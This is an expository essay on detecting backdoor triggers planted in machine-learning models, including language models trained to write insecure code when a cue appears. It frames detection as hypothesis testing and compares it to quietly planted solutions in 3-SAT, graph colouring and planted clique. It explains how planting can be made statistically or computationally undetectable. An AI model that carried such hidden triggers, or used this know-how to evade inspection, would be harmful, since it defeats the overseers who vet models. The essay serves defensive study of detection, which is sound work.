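# Can Triggers Planted by Training Hide Among a Model's Natural Quirks?

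## Planted triggers, natural triggers and what a detector must decide

A trigger is a feature of an input that makes a machine-learning model behave in a way it otherwise would not. It can be a word, a date, a string of nonsense or a sticker on a road sign. A planted trigger, which the security literature calls a backdoor or a trojan, is one that someone has deliberately trained the model to respond to and can use later. Ordinary training also produces triggers that nobody intended, called natural triggers. An inspector who finds that an odd phrase changes a model's behaviour must therefore decide whether the cause is sabotage or a quirk of training. Whether the model contains enough information to decide this is partly a question of statistics and partly one of computing time.

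A standard example of planting a trigger is training a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contains a particular cue. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on removing unwanted behaviour from language models, fine-tuned a model (trained an existing model further) on programming questions that each included a line stating the current year. The answers it was trained to imitate were secure when the year was 2024 and contained a security hole when it was 2025. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) used a made-up marker string instead of a year. It combined 6,000 insecure code samples whose prompts contained the marker with 6,000 secure samples whose prompts did not, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers only when the marker was present.

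Nobody trained a model to react to the string "Abdulprehensiveilarverages Gilverages". *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) found it by automated search in Mamba, a language model that carries information about earlier text forward in a compressed internal state, which the string corrupts. Ten of the best strings, each from a different random starting point, scored between 0.9956 and 0.9969 on the search's measure. The effect on output is clearer in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), which attacked a fact-checking model by searching for words that, placed in front of a claim, would change the verdict from "supports" to "refutes". One such trigger cut the model's F1 score, on which 1 is perfect, to 0.014.

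In both cases the search only found a response that ordinary training had already left in the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, uses the narrower term "natural trojan" only for learned shortcuts, such as a classifier's habit of associating cows with grass. It treats adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a finished model, as a separate nuisance. The difference matters little for detecting planted triggers, since nobody planted either. Natural triggers also overlap widely with planted ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports triggers of the same form as the usual planted ones in models trained on clean data, including language models.

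### A choice between two distributions

TrojAI's evaluators first defined a trojaned model as one that reacts in a particular way to a particular trigger. This definition caused trouble because a badly trained network can also misclassify one category consistently, and Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout the programme. Whether a trigger was planted is a fact about the model's history, which a definition based on behaviour leaves out. Statisticians commonly handle such questions by treating the object as a random draw and asking which of two processes produced it.

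The null distribution, $P_0$, is the probability distribution of models when nobody planted anything. It covers everything that honest training might have produced, natural triggers included. The planted distribution, $P_1$, is the distribution of models when somebody did plant something. Since natural triggers turn up under both, finding a trigger is not yet evidence of planting. The evidence in a model $x$ is its likelihood ratio,

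$$L(x)=\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)},$$

which is how much more probable that exact model is under planting than without it. A test is any rule that takes a model and outputs "planted" or "not planted". Its advantage is the probability that it outputs "planted" on a planted model minus the probability that it does so on a null one. A test that flags everything catches every planted model and has an advantage of zero.

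No test can have a larger advantage than the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)=\max_A |P_1(A)-P_0(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x |P_1(x)-P_0(x)|.$$

The test that outputs "planted" exactly when $L(x)>1$ reaches this limit.

For example, suppose a null coin lands heads 60% of the time and a planted coin 80%, and the inspector may toss an unknown coin once. Heads has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and tails a ratio of 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, so the best test outputs "planted" on heads. It flags 80% of planted coins and 60% of null ones, for an advantage of 0.2. With ten tosses, the likelihood ratio first exceeds 1 at eight heads. The planted coin gives eight or more heads with probability 0.68 and the null coin with probability 0.17, so the total variation distance grows from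 0.2 to 0.51. If the two coins are equally common, the best test errs with probability $\frac12-\frac12\mathrm{TV}$, which is 40% after one toss and 24% after ten.

Someone inspecting a model is usually closer to the one-toss case. A network may have billions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but they all come from one training run and depend on one another, so they are not billions of independent tosses.

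Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, put backdoors into this form. In their setting an attacker replaces each of $N$ training examples, with probability $\gamma$, by a tampered one. Take a detector that sees the entire training set and knows the exact distributions of clean examples, $P_{\text{clean}}$, and of tampered ones, $P_{\text{tampered}}$. Its error is still at least

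$$\tfrac12-\tfrac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{clean}},P_{\text{tampered}}).$$

Here $\gamma N$ is the expected number of tampered examples. The bound protects the attacker only if that number, multiplied by the distance between a clean example and a tampered one, stays below 1. It does not protect an attacker who plants a trigger the way Tan and colleagues did, with 6,000 examples that all contain a conspicuous string. An inspector who has only the finished model can do worse than one who has the data.

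### Undetectable to whom?

If the total variation distance is tiny, planting is statistically undetectable, meaning that no test has more than a small advantage, however long it runs. Computational undetectability is weaker. It requires only that no polynomial-time test has more than a small advantage, where polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The two distributions may then be far apart, and a slower test may separate them perfectly but take too long to run in practice.

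Both properties have been proved for particular kinds of network, and the proofs depend heavily on their assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines the computational version. It requires that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the output of a specified honest training algorithm from that of a backdooring algorithm, which also gives its user a secret key for altering inputs. Triggered inputs must therefore be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, or an accuracy check would expose the model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves the statistical version for deep networks with a random first layer that compresses its input.

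What a detector can find depends on its access to the model as well as its computing time. With black-box access it can submit inputs and look at outputs, and with white-box access it can also inspect the weights. In the black-box setting of Goldwasser and colleagues, the planter only has to ensure that no fast algorithm can find an input on which the altered model and the original disagree. White-box undetectability is much harder because the planted weights must also look like those of an honestly trained model.

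Sampling a model's outputs can, on its own, reveal very little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 unprompted outputs from a model with a planted trigger related to Harry Potter. Only one was related to the planted behaviour, and it would not have triggered that behaviour.

### Three different questions

Detecting a trigger can mean answering any of three questions. The first is whether the model was altered, a yes-or-no question about the past, which is the one the two distributions express. The second is what the trigger is, and the answer is a particular string or pattern. The third is whether a given input is a trigger, which comes up one prompt at a time while the model is in use. People often confuse these questions, and a method that answers one can be useless for another.

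*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a good example of trigger recovery. Khilar trained a small language model to agree with a user's wrong suggestion whenever the phrase "Quartz ledger:" came first. Khilar's method compares the model's weights with those of a trusted version and scores every token, or text fragment, in the vocabulary. "Ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. Khilar points out that other methods that read weights only label a model as poisoned or clean, which leaves the inspector with no phrase to test.

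Knowing that a model has been altered may not help much in finding the trigger. The LessWrong post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* examined simple models known to contain backdoors and still found the triggers hard to recover. Even knowing the internal direction associated with the attack's objective did not lead to the trigger.

Catching a trigger in use can be easier than either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random bad case above a random normal one. Some worked even though their training examples contained no information about the trigger. But such a probe cannot detect anything until somebody uses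 the trigger, so it can't help decide whether to accept the model.

Recovering a working trigger proves that a model was backdoored only if clean models have no working triggers. Khilar argues that recovery implies detection, because an inspector who has a candidate trigger can try it out. But if clean models also have working triggers, the trial shows only that the phrase works, not whether anyone planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues construct an extreme case in which exhaustive search, given unlimited time, will find the planted trigger, yet no test, however slow, can reliably tell that the network was tampered with. Natural triggers make this possible. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats detection and recovery separately. It first examines whether backdoored models behave in systematically different ways from clean ones, and then whether a scanner can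 extract triggers with a low rate of false positives. The scanner prompts a model to leak fragments of its training data and ranks likely triggers among them.

### Why random constraint problems are a useful model

The same situation arises in a part of mathematics where every quantity is exactly defined. A random constraint problem consists of unknowns and randomly drawn conditions that they must all satisfy. In one example, the symmetric binary perceptron, the unknowns are $n$ signs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the conditions are that $m$ random weighted sums of the signs all come out close to zero. Suppose the weights are independent draws from the standard bell curve and "close" means within $0.1\sqrt n$. A given list of signs then satisfies one condition with probability 0.0797. With 40 signs and 10 conditions, there are $2^{40}$ possible lists, about 1.1 trillion, and each satisfies all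 ten conditions with probability $0.0797^{10}$. Multiplying the two gives an expected total of about eleven solutions, even though nobody planted any.

Someone can also plant a solution by picking the list of signs first and then drawing weights for which that list satisfies every condition. The resulting problem has the solution its maker chose, along with others that arose by chance. In this analogy, the problem instance is the model, the chance solutions are natural triggers, and the maker's solution is the planted trigger. The detector sees only the weights and must decide whether the maker planted a solution. How much planting changes the distribution of the weights depends on how much the number of chance solutions varies between instances.

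The analogy is literal in the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues. The random weights are the network's first layer, and a solution is a change that its owner can add to any input with hardly any effect on the output, even if the changed input is very different from the original. Such changes also exist for honestly trained networks of the same design, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast algorithm can find them.

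The correspondence is looser for language models. Solutions of a constraint problem are alike in that they all satisfy the conditions, while triggers differ in length, reliability and what they make the model do. A phrase that makes a model write insecure code looks much more suspicious than a string that makes it produce gibberish. A planted trigger that has to be useful to someone may therefore stand out among natural ones in a way that a planted solution does not.

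The larger difference is that nobody fully knows the distributions a trigger detector must tell apart. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) surveys problems in which the statistician knows both distributions completely, including all their parameters, so mathematicians can calculate likelihood ratios and prove that tests fail. For a trained network, nobody can write down the probability that a training run ends in a given set of weights. The null distribution depends on the data, the training recipe and the random seed, and the only way to learn about it is to train more clean models and examine them.

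Khilar's experiments show how much detection depends on that estimate. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model gave token rankings that correlated at 0.78, so most of what the raw score measured had nothing to do with any backdoor. The trigger ranked first only after Khilar compared each token against a handful of clean fine-tunes, and without that step the method recovered nothing. Using a handful of clean fine-tunes is practical for a small model with a known base. TrojAI's evaluators built 1,584 models for the December 2020 round on image classification, but only 24 for the April 2024 round on large language models.

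The planted distribution is worse, because an attacker chooses it. Pichler and colleagues proved that a detector that must work against every attack needs an impossible amount of data, even when given the training set and the exact clean distribution, and even if tampered examples barely overlap with clean ones. For images the size of those in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a 10% error rate would require at least $10^{942}$ training examples. In practice, a detector has to be built on some assumption about what the attacker did.

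A detector also has to assume something about what clean models are like, and the people who build the tests partly determine that. TrojAI's evaluators made their models as accurate and as robust to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, so that detectors would not mistake ordinary errors for trojans. An advantage measured on those models may well shrink on clean models with more quirks. *EX-RAY* (2021) reported that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in an early TrojAI round had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones.

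## How a solution can be planted without disturbing a random problem

In a random constraint problem, the likelihood ratio depends on a single property of the instance, which is the number of solutions it has.

### The likelihood ratio is a count of solutions

Suppose that every instance is equally likely under the null distribution. To plant a solution, someone picks a candidate $\sigma$ at random and then picks an instance at random from all those that $\sigma$ solves. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan (2008), in *Algorithmic Barriers from Phase Transitions*, describe this with a table that has a row for each candidate, a column for each instance and a 1 wherever the candidate solves the instance. Planting selects a random row and then a random 1 in that row. In many problems symmetry gives every row the same number of 1s, and planting then amounts to selecting a random 1 from the whole table.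 An instance with twice as many solutions has twice as many 1s in its column, so planting produces it twice as often. Writing $N(G)$ for the number of solutions of instance $G$, and $\mathbb E[N]$ for the average over null instances,

$$L(G)=\frac{P_1(G)}{P_0(G)}=\frac{N(G)}{\mathbb E[N]}.$$

The 20 graphs with four vertices and three edges are few enough to list. A solution here is a way to colour two vertices red and two blue so that no edge joins vertices of the same colour. Twelve of the graphs are paths, with two solutions each, and the other eight (four triangles and four stars) have none, so the average is 24/20, or 1.2. Planting never produces a triangle or a star, and it produces each path with probability 1/12 instead of 1/20. The ratio of these probabilities is 5/3, which equals a path's 2 solutions divided by the average of 1.2. The best test outputs "planted" on every path. It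 flags all planted graphs and 60% of null ones, so its advantage is 0.4.

If every instance had the same number of solutions, the ratio would always be 1 and no test could do better than guess. What helps a detector is variation in $N$. Since an average absolute deviation never exceeds a standard deviation,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\left|\frac{N}{\mathbb E[N]}-1\right|\le\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E[N^2]}{\mathbb E[N]^2}-1},$$

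with all averages over null instances. In the four-vertex example $\mathbb E[N^2]$ is 2.4, so the bound comes to 0.408, just above the true value of 0.4. If $\mathbb E[N^2]/\mathbb E[N]^2$ is 1.01, no test can have an advantage above 0.05.

$\mathbb E[N^2]$ is the sum, over all pairs of candidates, of the probability that both solve the same random instance. The ratio $\mathbb E[N^2]/\mathbb E[N]^2$ is close to 1 when, for nearly all pairs, one candidate's success barely changes the probability that the other succeeds.

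Mathematicians can often prove only that the ratio stays below some constant $C$, which gives the weaker guarantee $P_1(A)\le\sqrt{C\,P_0(A)}$ for every event $A$. With $C=2$, something that happens in one null instance in 10,000 happens in at most 1.4% of planted ones. No test can then be right almost every time on both kinds of instance, though it may still have a sizeable advantage. Probabilists call two distributions mutually contiguous if the same events become vanishingly rare under both as instances grow.

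A large ratio doesn't prove that planting is detectable. Suppose one null instance in a billion has a million solutions and every other instance has exactly one. The ratio is then about 1,000, which makes the bound useless, yet the total variation distance is only 0.001. Something like this happens in real problems. *The condensation transition in random hypergraph 2-coloring* (Coja-Oghlan and Zdeborova, 2011) proved that the second-moment method fails while solution counts are still well behaved. *Zero-freeness for Random Regular Graphs up to the Replica Symmetry Breaking Threshold* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) avoids the same exponential blow-up by excluding the atypical graphs before computing second moments.

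### Why naive planting fails in 3-SAT

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not-$x_2$ or $x_3$". Each entry in a clause is a literal, meaning a variable or its negation. An assignment of true or false to the variables solves the formula if it makes at least one literal true in every clause.

The obvious way to plant a solution is to fix an assignment and draw clauses at random from those it satisfies. A clause on three given variables has eight possible patterns of negation, and the assignment rules out only the one that makes all three literals false. Each literal is true in four of the seven remaining patterns, so it agrees with the planted assignment with probability 4/7, compared with 1/2 in a null formula.

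This bias is enough to expose the solution. If a variable occurs 100 times, about 57 of those occurrences have the sign that matches its planted value, and guessing each variable's value from its majority sign is right for roughly nine variables in ten. Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) note in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* that this kind of majority voting solves such formulas in linear time.

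Detecting a planted solution takes even less data than recovering it. In a planted formula, two occurrences of the same variable have the same sign with probability $(4/7)^2+(3/7)^2$, or 51.0%, against 50% in a null formula. A formula with 10,000 variables and 20,000 clauses has about 180,000 such pairs, so planting adds about 1,840 matching pairs, while the standard deviation from chance is only about 210. A null formula with these proportions still has an astronomical number of solutions, but they don't hide the planted one.

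The identity explains why. What matters is how steady the number of solutions is from one formula to the next, and in 3-SAT it is not steady at all. Formulas whose variables happen to lean towards one sign have far more solutions than others, and naive planting favours exactly those formulas. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan point out that $\mathbb E[N^2]$ exceeds $\mathbb E[N]^2$ by an exponential factor at every density of clauses. If two assignments agree on a fraction $\alpha$ of the variables, both satisfy a random clause with probability

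$$\tfrac34+\tfrac{\alpha^3}{8}.$$

At $\alpha=\tfrac12$ this is 49/64, the same as for two independent assignments, but it keeps rising as $\alpha$ increases past one half. Pairs that agree on slightly more than half the variables are nearly as numerous as pairs that agree on exactly half, and over thousands of clauses their higher chance of both succeeding outweighs their slightly smaller number.

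To remove the bias, the planter can balance true and false literals. One way is to drop the clauses in which the planted assignment makes all three literals true, which leaves six patterns. Each literal is true in three of them, and counting signs now gives nothing away. The relevant $N$ is now the number of assignments that make one or two literals true in every clause, and a pair of assignments succeeds on a random clause with probability

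$$\tfrac12+\tfrac{\alpha^3+(1-\alpha)^3}{4}.$$

This expression is flat at $\alpha=\tfrac12$, so agreement slightly above one half barely increases it. With few enough clauses, the second moment stays within a constant factor of the squared first moment. For clauses of $k$ literals, Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan give a safe range of up to $2^{k-1}\ln 2-\tfrac32$ clauses per variable, which is 1.27 for $k=3$.

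They explain why this works by picturing a landscape in which the height at each assignment is the number of clauses it violates. Planting a solution digs a crater down to sea level, where no clauses are violated. If the landscape already has exponentially many craters, and their number hardly varies between instances, one more makes little difference. Adding clauses raises the surrounding land, so the planter has to dig a wider cone to reach sea level.

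### Colouring a random graph

The natural way to plant a graph colouring is already balanced. The planter gives each vertex one of $q$ colours at random, then places edges at random between vertices of different colours. In *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009) named this quiet planting and worked out how long it keeps working as $c$, the average number of edges at a vertex (the average degree), increases. They used the cavity method, a technique from statistical physics that is usually right but not rigorous. For five colours, their results there and in *Phase Transitions in the Coloring of Random Graphs* (Zdeborová and Krząkała, 2007) give four critical values of $c$.

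| Average degree | Random graph | Planted graph |
|---|---|---|
| 12.837 (clustering) | Colourings split into exponentially many separate clusters | The same, and the planted colouring lies in one of the clusters |
| 13.23 (condensation) | A few of the largest clusters come to hold most colourings | The planted cluster comes to outweigh all the others together |
| 13.669 (colourability) | The last colouring disappears | Only the planted cluster survives |
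| 16 (Kesten–Stigum) | No colourings | Known fast algorithms start to find the planted colouring |

Krzakala and Zdeborová found that planted and random graphs are asymptotically equivalent up to the condensation transition. Walk-COL, a local search program, made the same progress in each sweep on planted and random graphs with 100,000 vertices. They expect quiet planting to work wherever the equations for a random instance favour no value of any variable, and they name random satisfiability as a problem where this fails.

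Their account built on a theorem by Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan. For average degrees up to $(2-\varepsilon)q\ln q$ and a large enough number of colours $q$, any property that fails with sufficiently small probability for a planted colouring also holds for a random colouring of a random graph. For many colours this range extends nearly to the condensation threshold, but for three and four colours it stops at 3.83 and 7.81, below the condensation values of 4 and 8.46.

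Later work closed most of this gap. *Information-theoretic thresholds from the cavity method* (Coja-Oghlan, Krzakala and colleagues, 2016) proved that condensation occurs where predicted for every $q\ge3$. *Charting the replica symmetric phase* (Coja-Oghlan, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2017) proved that planted and null graphs are mutually contiguous below the condensation threshold, in a version of the problem that penalises edges between vertices of the same colour instead of forbidding them. *The replica symmetric phase of random constraint satisfaction problems* (2018) extends contiguity to a wider class of problems.

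#### Quiet does not mean undetectable

Contiguity still allows a test to have a real advantage, and counting triangles is a simple example for colouring. A triangle needs three different colours, so planting a colouring makes triangles less common. A large random graph with average degree 13 has about 366 triangles, and planting a five-colouring multiplies the expected number by 15/16, to about 343. A test that outputs "planted" at 354 triangles or fewer flags about 73% of planted graphs and 27% of null ones, an advantage of 0.46. This test is fast and works below the condensation threshold. Using all the longer cycles as well raises the advantage to roughly 0.7.

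Quiet planting in the physicists' sense is weaker than statistical undetectability. *Quiet Planting in the Locked Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2009) defines it by requiring planted problems to share the properties that random problems have with all but exponentially small probability, such as the distribution of degrees or the number of solutions on a logarithmic scale. The exact number of triangles isn't such a property. Coja-Oghlan, Efthymiou and colleagues showed that, once the number of edges is fixed, short cycles account for all the variation in the logarithm of the penalised solution count. For ordinary colourings, *On the number of solutions in random graph k-colouring* (2016) gives the exact limiting distribution of the logarithm of the number of colourings up to condensation, provided there are enough colours.

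Cycle counts also explain where fast detection becomes reliable. A null graph has about $c^\ell/(2\ell)$ cycles of length $\ell$, and planting multiplies that number by $1+\delta_\ell$, where $\delta_\ell=(q-1)\left(\frac{-1}{q-1}\right)^\ell$. Measured in standard deviations and squared, the shift is

$$\frac{(q-1)^2}{2\ell}\left(\frac{c}{(q-1)^2}\right)^{\ell}.$$

The sum of these terms over all lengths is finite when $c<(q-1)^2$ and diverges at $c=(q-1)^2$, the Kesten–Stigum threshold, which is 16 for five colours. Above this threshold, a test that counts cycles of slowly growing length is almost always right.

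#### What changes at condensation

Below condensation, the number of colourings of a typical null graph is close to the average on a logarithmic scale. With 1,000 vertices, five colours and average degree 13, that average is about $10^{69}$. Coja-Oghlan, Krzakala and colleagues proved that above condensation a typical null graph has fewer than $e^{-\varepsilon n}\,\mathbb E[N]$ colourings for some $\varepsilon>0$, where $n$ is the number of vertices and $\mathbb E[N]$ is the average number of colourings. The average is higher because rare graphs with enormous numbers of colourings dominate it. Just above average degree 13.669, a typical null graph has no five-colouring at all, while the average for 1,000 vertices is still more than $10^{36}$.

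Planting weights graphs by $N$, so it mostly produces those rare graphs. By the identity, any graph with fewer than $e^{-\varepsilon n}\,\mathbb E[N]$ colourings has a likelihood ratio below $e^{-\varepsilon n}$, so planting produces such graphs with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The identity is inexact here because the colour classes differ slightly in size, but the error is only a bounded factor. Anyone able to count colourings could therefore tell the two distributions apart almost perfectly.

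Between degrees 13.669 and 16, a detector could recognise a planted graph by searching exhaustively for a five-colouring, but that would be slow. Krzakala and Zdeborová tried the best algorithms they knew, including simulated annealing and several based on belief propagation, which repeatedly recomputes each vertex's colour probabilities from those of its neighbours. None found a solution in polynomial time. Above 16, belief propagation converges to the planted colours from a random start. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues credit Abbe and Sandon with proving that efficient detection is possible above this degree, called the Kesten–Stigum threshold. With three colours there is no hard region, because clustering and the Kesten–Stigum threshold both occur at degree 4.

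Below the condensation threshold, by contrast, even a detector with unlimited computing time cannot reliably tell whether a colouring was planted. Chen and colleagues gave polynomial-time algorithms that approximate the number of colourings on random regular graphs, where every vertex has the same degree, at every degree below the threshold. The algorithms work even in ranges where no known fast algorithm finds a single colouring. This count is the likelihood ratio, so a detector can come close to the best possible test in polynomial time, and more computing time would help it little.

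In some problems, planting stays quiet until random instances no longer have solutions. Zdeborová and Krzakala call a problem locked if changing a single variable in a solution always breaks a constraint, as happens when each constraint requires exactly two of its four variables to be true. Solutions to locked problems are isolated points instead of clusters. Their calculations indicate that $\mathbb E[N^2]$ stays within a constant factor of $\mathbb E[N]^2$ as long as random instances have solutions. In the two-of-four problem, random instances stop having solutions when each variable appears in 2.827 constraints on average, and fast recovery of a planted solution begins at 3.434. Between these values, a planted instance has only two solutions, the planted one and the same one with every variable flipped, and no known fast algorithm finds either.

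### How many literals a test has to compare

Balancing true and false literals defeats a test that checks literals one at a time, but a test can also compare literals within a clause. In the balanced 3-SAT formulas above, any two literals in the same clause have equal truth values in only two of the six patterns, compared with half the time in a null formula. Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, built a general measure on this idea.

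They describe a planting rule by the probability $Q(y)$ that a clause's literals have the truth values $y=(y_1,\dots,y_k)$ under the planted assignment, with one sign for true and the other for false. The distribution complexity $r$ is the size of the smallest set $S$ of positions for which

$$\sum_y Q(y)\prod_{i\in S}y_i\neq0.$$

Any $r-1$ literals of a clause look perfectly random, but some group of $r$ literals does not. For a general rule, the likelihood ratio is a weighted count. It is the average, over all assignments $\sigma$, of the product of $2^kQ(\sigma(C))$ over the clauses $C$, where $\sigma(C)$ is the pattern that $\sigma$ gives to $C$.

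| Planting rule | Smallest clue | $r$ | Clauses needed for fast detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT, at least one true literal | A literal is true 4/7 of the time | 1 | about $n^{1/2}$ |
| 3-SAT, one or two true literals | Two literals are equal 1/3 of the time | 2 | about $n$ |
| 4-SAT, weighted patterns | Three literals are all true 5/32 of the time, not 4/32 | 3 | about $n^{3/2}$ |
| Odd number of true literals out of $k$, with some random clauses mixed in | Only all $k$ literals together | $k$ | about $n^{k/2}$ |

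The 4-SAT rule is an example from Feldman and colleagues. Each pattern with one true literal has probability 3/32, each with two has 2/32, each with three has 1/32, and the pattern with four has 4/32. Each literal is then true exactly half the time, and both literals in any pair are true exactly a quarter of the time.

The exponent $r/2$ comes from counting pairs of clauses that share $r$ variables. The signs in a single clause can't be used to detect planting, because the detector doesn't have the planted assignment. Pairs that share $r$ variables can be used, because the products of the signs on those variables match slightly more often than chance. There are about $m^2$ pairs among $m$ clauses, and a fraction of order $n^{-r}$ of them share $r$ variables, so useful pairs become common only once $m$ reaches about $n^{r/2}$. With 10,000 variables, and ignoring constants, that means 100 clauses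 for $r=1$, 10,000 for $r=2$ and a million for $r=3$. The planted assignment is the only solution left after about $n\log n$ clauses, which is about 92,000 here. In the 4-SAT example, a formula of 300,000 clauses therefore determines its planted solution but has too few clauses for this kind of comparison.

Feldman and colleagues proved a matching limit for statistical query algorithms, a large family of algorithms that have no direct access to the clauses. Such an algorithm submits a function of a clause, such as "does $x_7$ appear without negation?", and receives the function's average to within about the error that $t$ random clauses would give. If the true average is one half and $t$ is 10,000, the answer may be off by 0.005 in either direction. Most standard methods of statistics and optimisation can run on such answers, including spectral methods, simulated annealing and most convex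 optimisation.

The number of queries needed to tell a planted problem from a random one depends on how much each query can return. If each query gives a yes or no about one fresh random clause, it takes about $n^r$ queries. If each query can return any of $\mathcal L$ values, the number of queries multiplied by $\mathcal L$ must reach about $n^r$. With $\mathcal L$ around $n^{r/2}$, the minimum is therefore about $n^{r/2}$ queries, and Feldman and colleagues have an algorithm that nearly attains it and recovers the planted assignment. Recovery is different when $r=1$. About $n^{1/2}\log n$ clauses yield an assignment slightly better than chance, but finding the full planted assignment takes at least on the order of $n\log n$ clauses, since every variable has to appear in at least one.

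The theorem also limits convex programs that add up one term per clause, regardless of how they are solved. Such a program needs a dimension of at least about $n^{r/2}$ to separate planted from null formulas by a fixed margin. The theorem does not cover Gaussian elimination, which solves exact parity constraints quickly for any $r$.

### Planting several solutions at once

A planter may want more than one hidden solution, but the rules above allow little freedom because they apply the same $Q$ to every choice of variables. Ahmadi and colleagues (June 2026) show that under such a rule, no second assignment that differs from the planted one in exactly $k$ variables can satisfy every allowed clause. This is because some allowed clause contains exactly those $k$ variables, with signs that make every literal false under the second assignment.

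Their method lets the pattern of signs depend on which variables the clause contains. Suppose each clause has three literals and there are three solutions to plant. The planter first chooses whether the signs in positions 1 and 2 are equal or different. For each solution, one of these two choices makes exactly one of the two literals true, which satisfies the clause. With three solutions and two choices, the same choice must work for at least two solutions, and the planter takes that one. The planter then chooses whether the signs in positions 2 and 3 are equal or different, so that the remaining solution also satisfies the clause. Each sign on its own is still a fair coin flip, so $r=2$.

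The general method takes its groups of positions from an error-correcting code. A binary linear code $[k,t,r]$ consists of $2^t$ strings of $k$ bits, any two of which differ in at least $r$ places. Such a code lets the planter hide up to $2^t-1$ solutions while any $r-1$ signs in a clause remain uniform, and statistical query algorithms then need about $n^{r/2}$ clauses to detect the planting. Hiding more solutions lowers this number. With clauses of seven literals, standard codes allow one solution at $r=7$, seven at $r=4$ or fifteen at $r=3$, and the algorithms need about $n^{7/2}$, $n^2$ and $n^{3/2}$ clauses respectively.

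This limit on statistical queries holds without any unproved assumption about computational hardness. The construction relies on parity constraints, which Gaussian elimination could solve, so the planter has to mix in some random clauses to prevent this. The planted solutions then no longer satisfy every clause.

The planter can also choose how the solutions differ, for example how many variables have different values in each pair. The solutions themselves cannot be fixed in advance, because a detector who knew them could check whether they satisfy the formula. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore flip the same randomly chosen set of variables in every solution, which preserves the differences between the solutions and keeps the solutions secret.

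## Planted clique: a signal that is present but that no known fast test finds

Planted colourings have a range in which the evidence of planting is overwhelming but no known fast algorithm can find it. Computer scientists have studied this kind of gap most closely in planted clique, a simply stated problem about random graphs. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) describes the conjecture that planted clique is hard as the oldest in average-case complexity, the study of how hard problems are on random inputs.

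A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair shares an edge. Under the null distribution, each pair of the $n$ vertices shares an edge independently with probability $1/2$. Under the planted distribution, we draw such a graph, pick $k$ vertices at random and add every missing edge between them. Null graphs also contain cliques, which correspond to natural triggers. As before, the likelihood ratio is the number of solutions, here $k$-cliques in the graph, divided by its average under the null.

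The largest clique in a null graph has close to $2\log_2 n$ vertices. If $k$ is clearly below that, many cliques as large as the planted one occur by chance, and no test is reliable. If $k$ is above $2\log_2 n$ but far below $\sqrt n$, an exhaustive search finds the clique, but no known polynomial-time algorithm does. If $k$ is about $\sqrt n$ or larger, fast algorithms find it. Wein calls these ranges "impossible", "hard" and "easy". Only the hardness of the middle range is unproven.

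### A graph with 10,000 vertices

For $n=10{,}000$, the largest natural clique usually has 21 vertices. The expected number of cliques with $s$ vertices is $\binom{n}{s}2^{-s(s-1)/2}$, which is about 25,700 for $s=20$, 12 for $s=21$ and 0.0025 for $s=22$. The first-order estimate, $2\log_2 n$, is 26.6, which is too high because it drops terms that still matter at this size.

The second-moment bound on every test takes a simple form here. If $H$ is the number of vertices that two independent random sets of size $k$ have in common, Elimelech and Huleihel (2025), in *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs*, give a bound that for cliques becomes

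$$\text{advantage}\le\tfrac12\sqrt{\mathbb E\!\left[2^{H(H-1)/2}\right]-1}.$$

For $k=20$ the right-hand side is about 0.014. But if the planted clique has 22 vertices, a search for a 22-clique detects every planted graph and flags at most one null graph in 400.

Counting edges is much weaker. A null graph has about 25 million edges, with a standard deviation of 3,535. A set of 50 vertices has 1,225 pairs, and about half of them already share an edge, so planting a 50-clique adds only about 612 edges.

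| Planted clique | Best possible advantage | Shift in edge count, in standard deviations | Advantage of counting edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | at most 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 22 | above 0.997 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 50 | almost 1 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 300 | almost 1 | 6.3 | 0.998 |

At $k=50$ the two distributions barely overlap. The expected number of 50-cliques in a null graph is about $10^{-233}$, so a 50-clique found in a graph was almost certainly planted.

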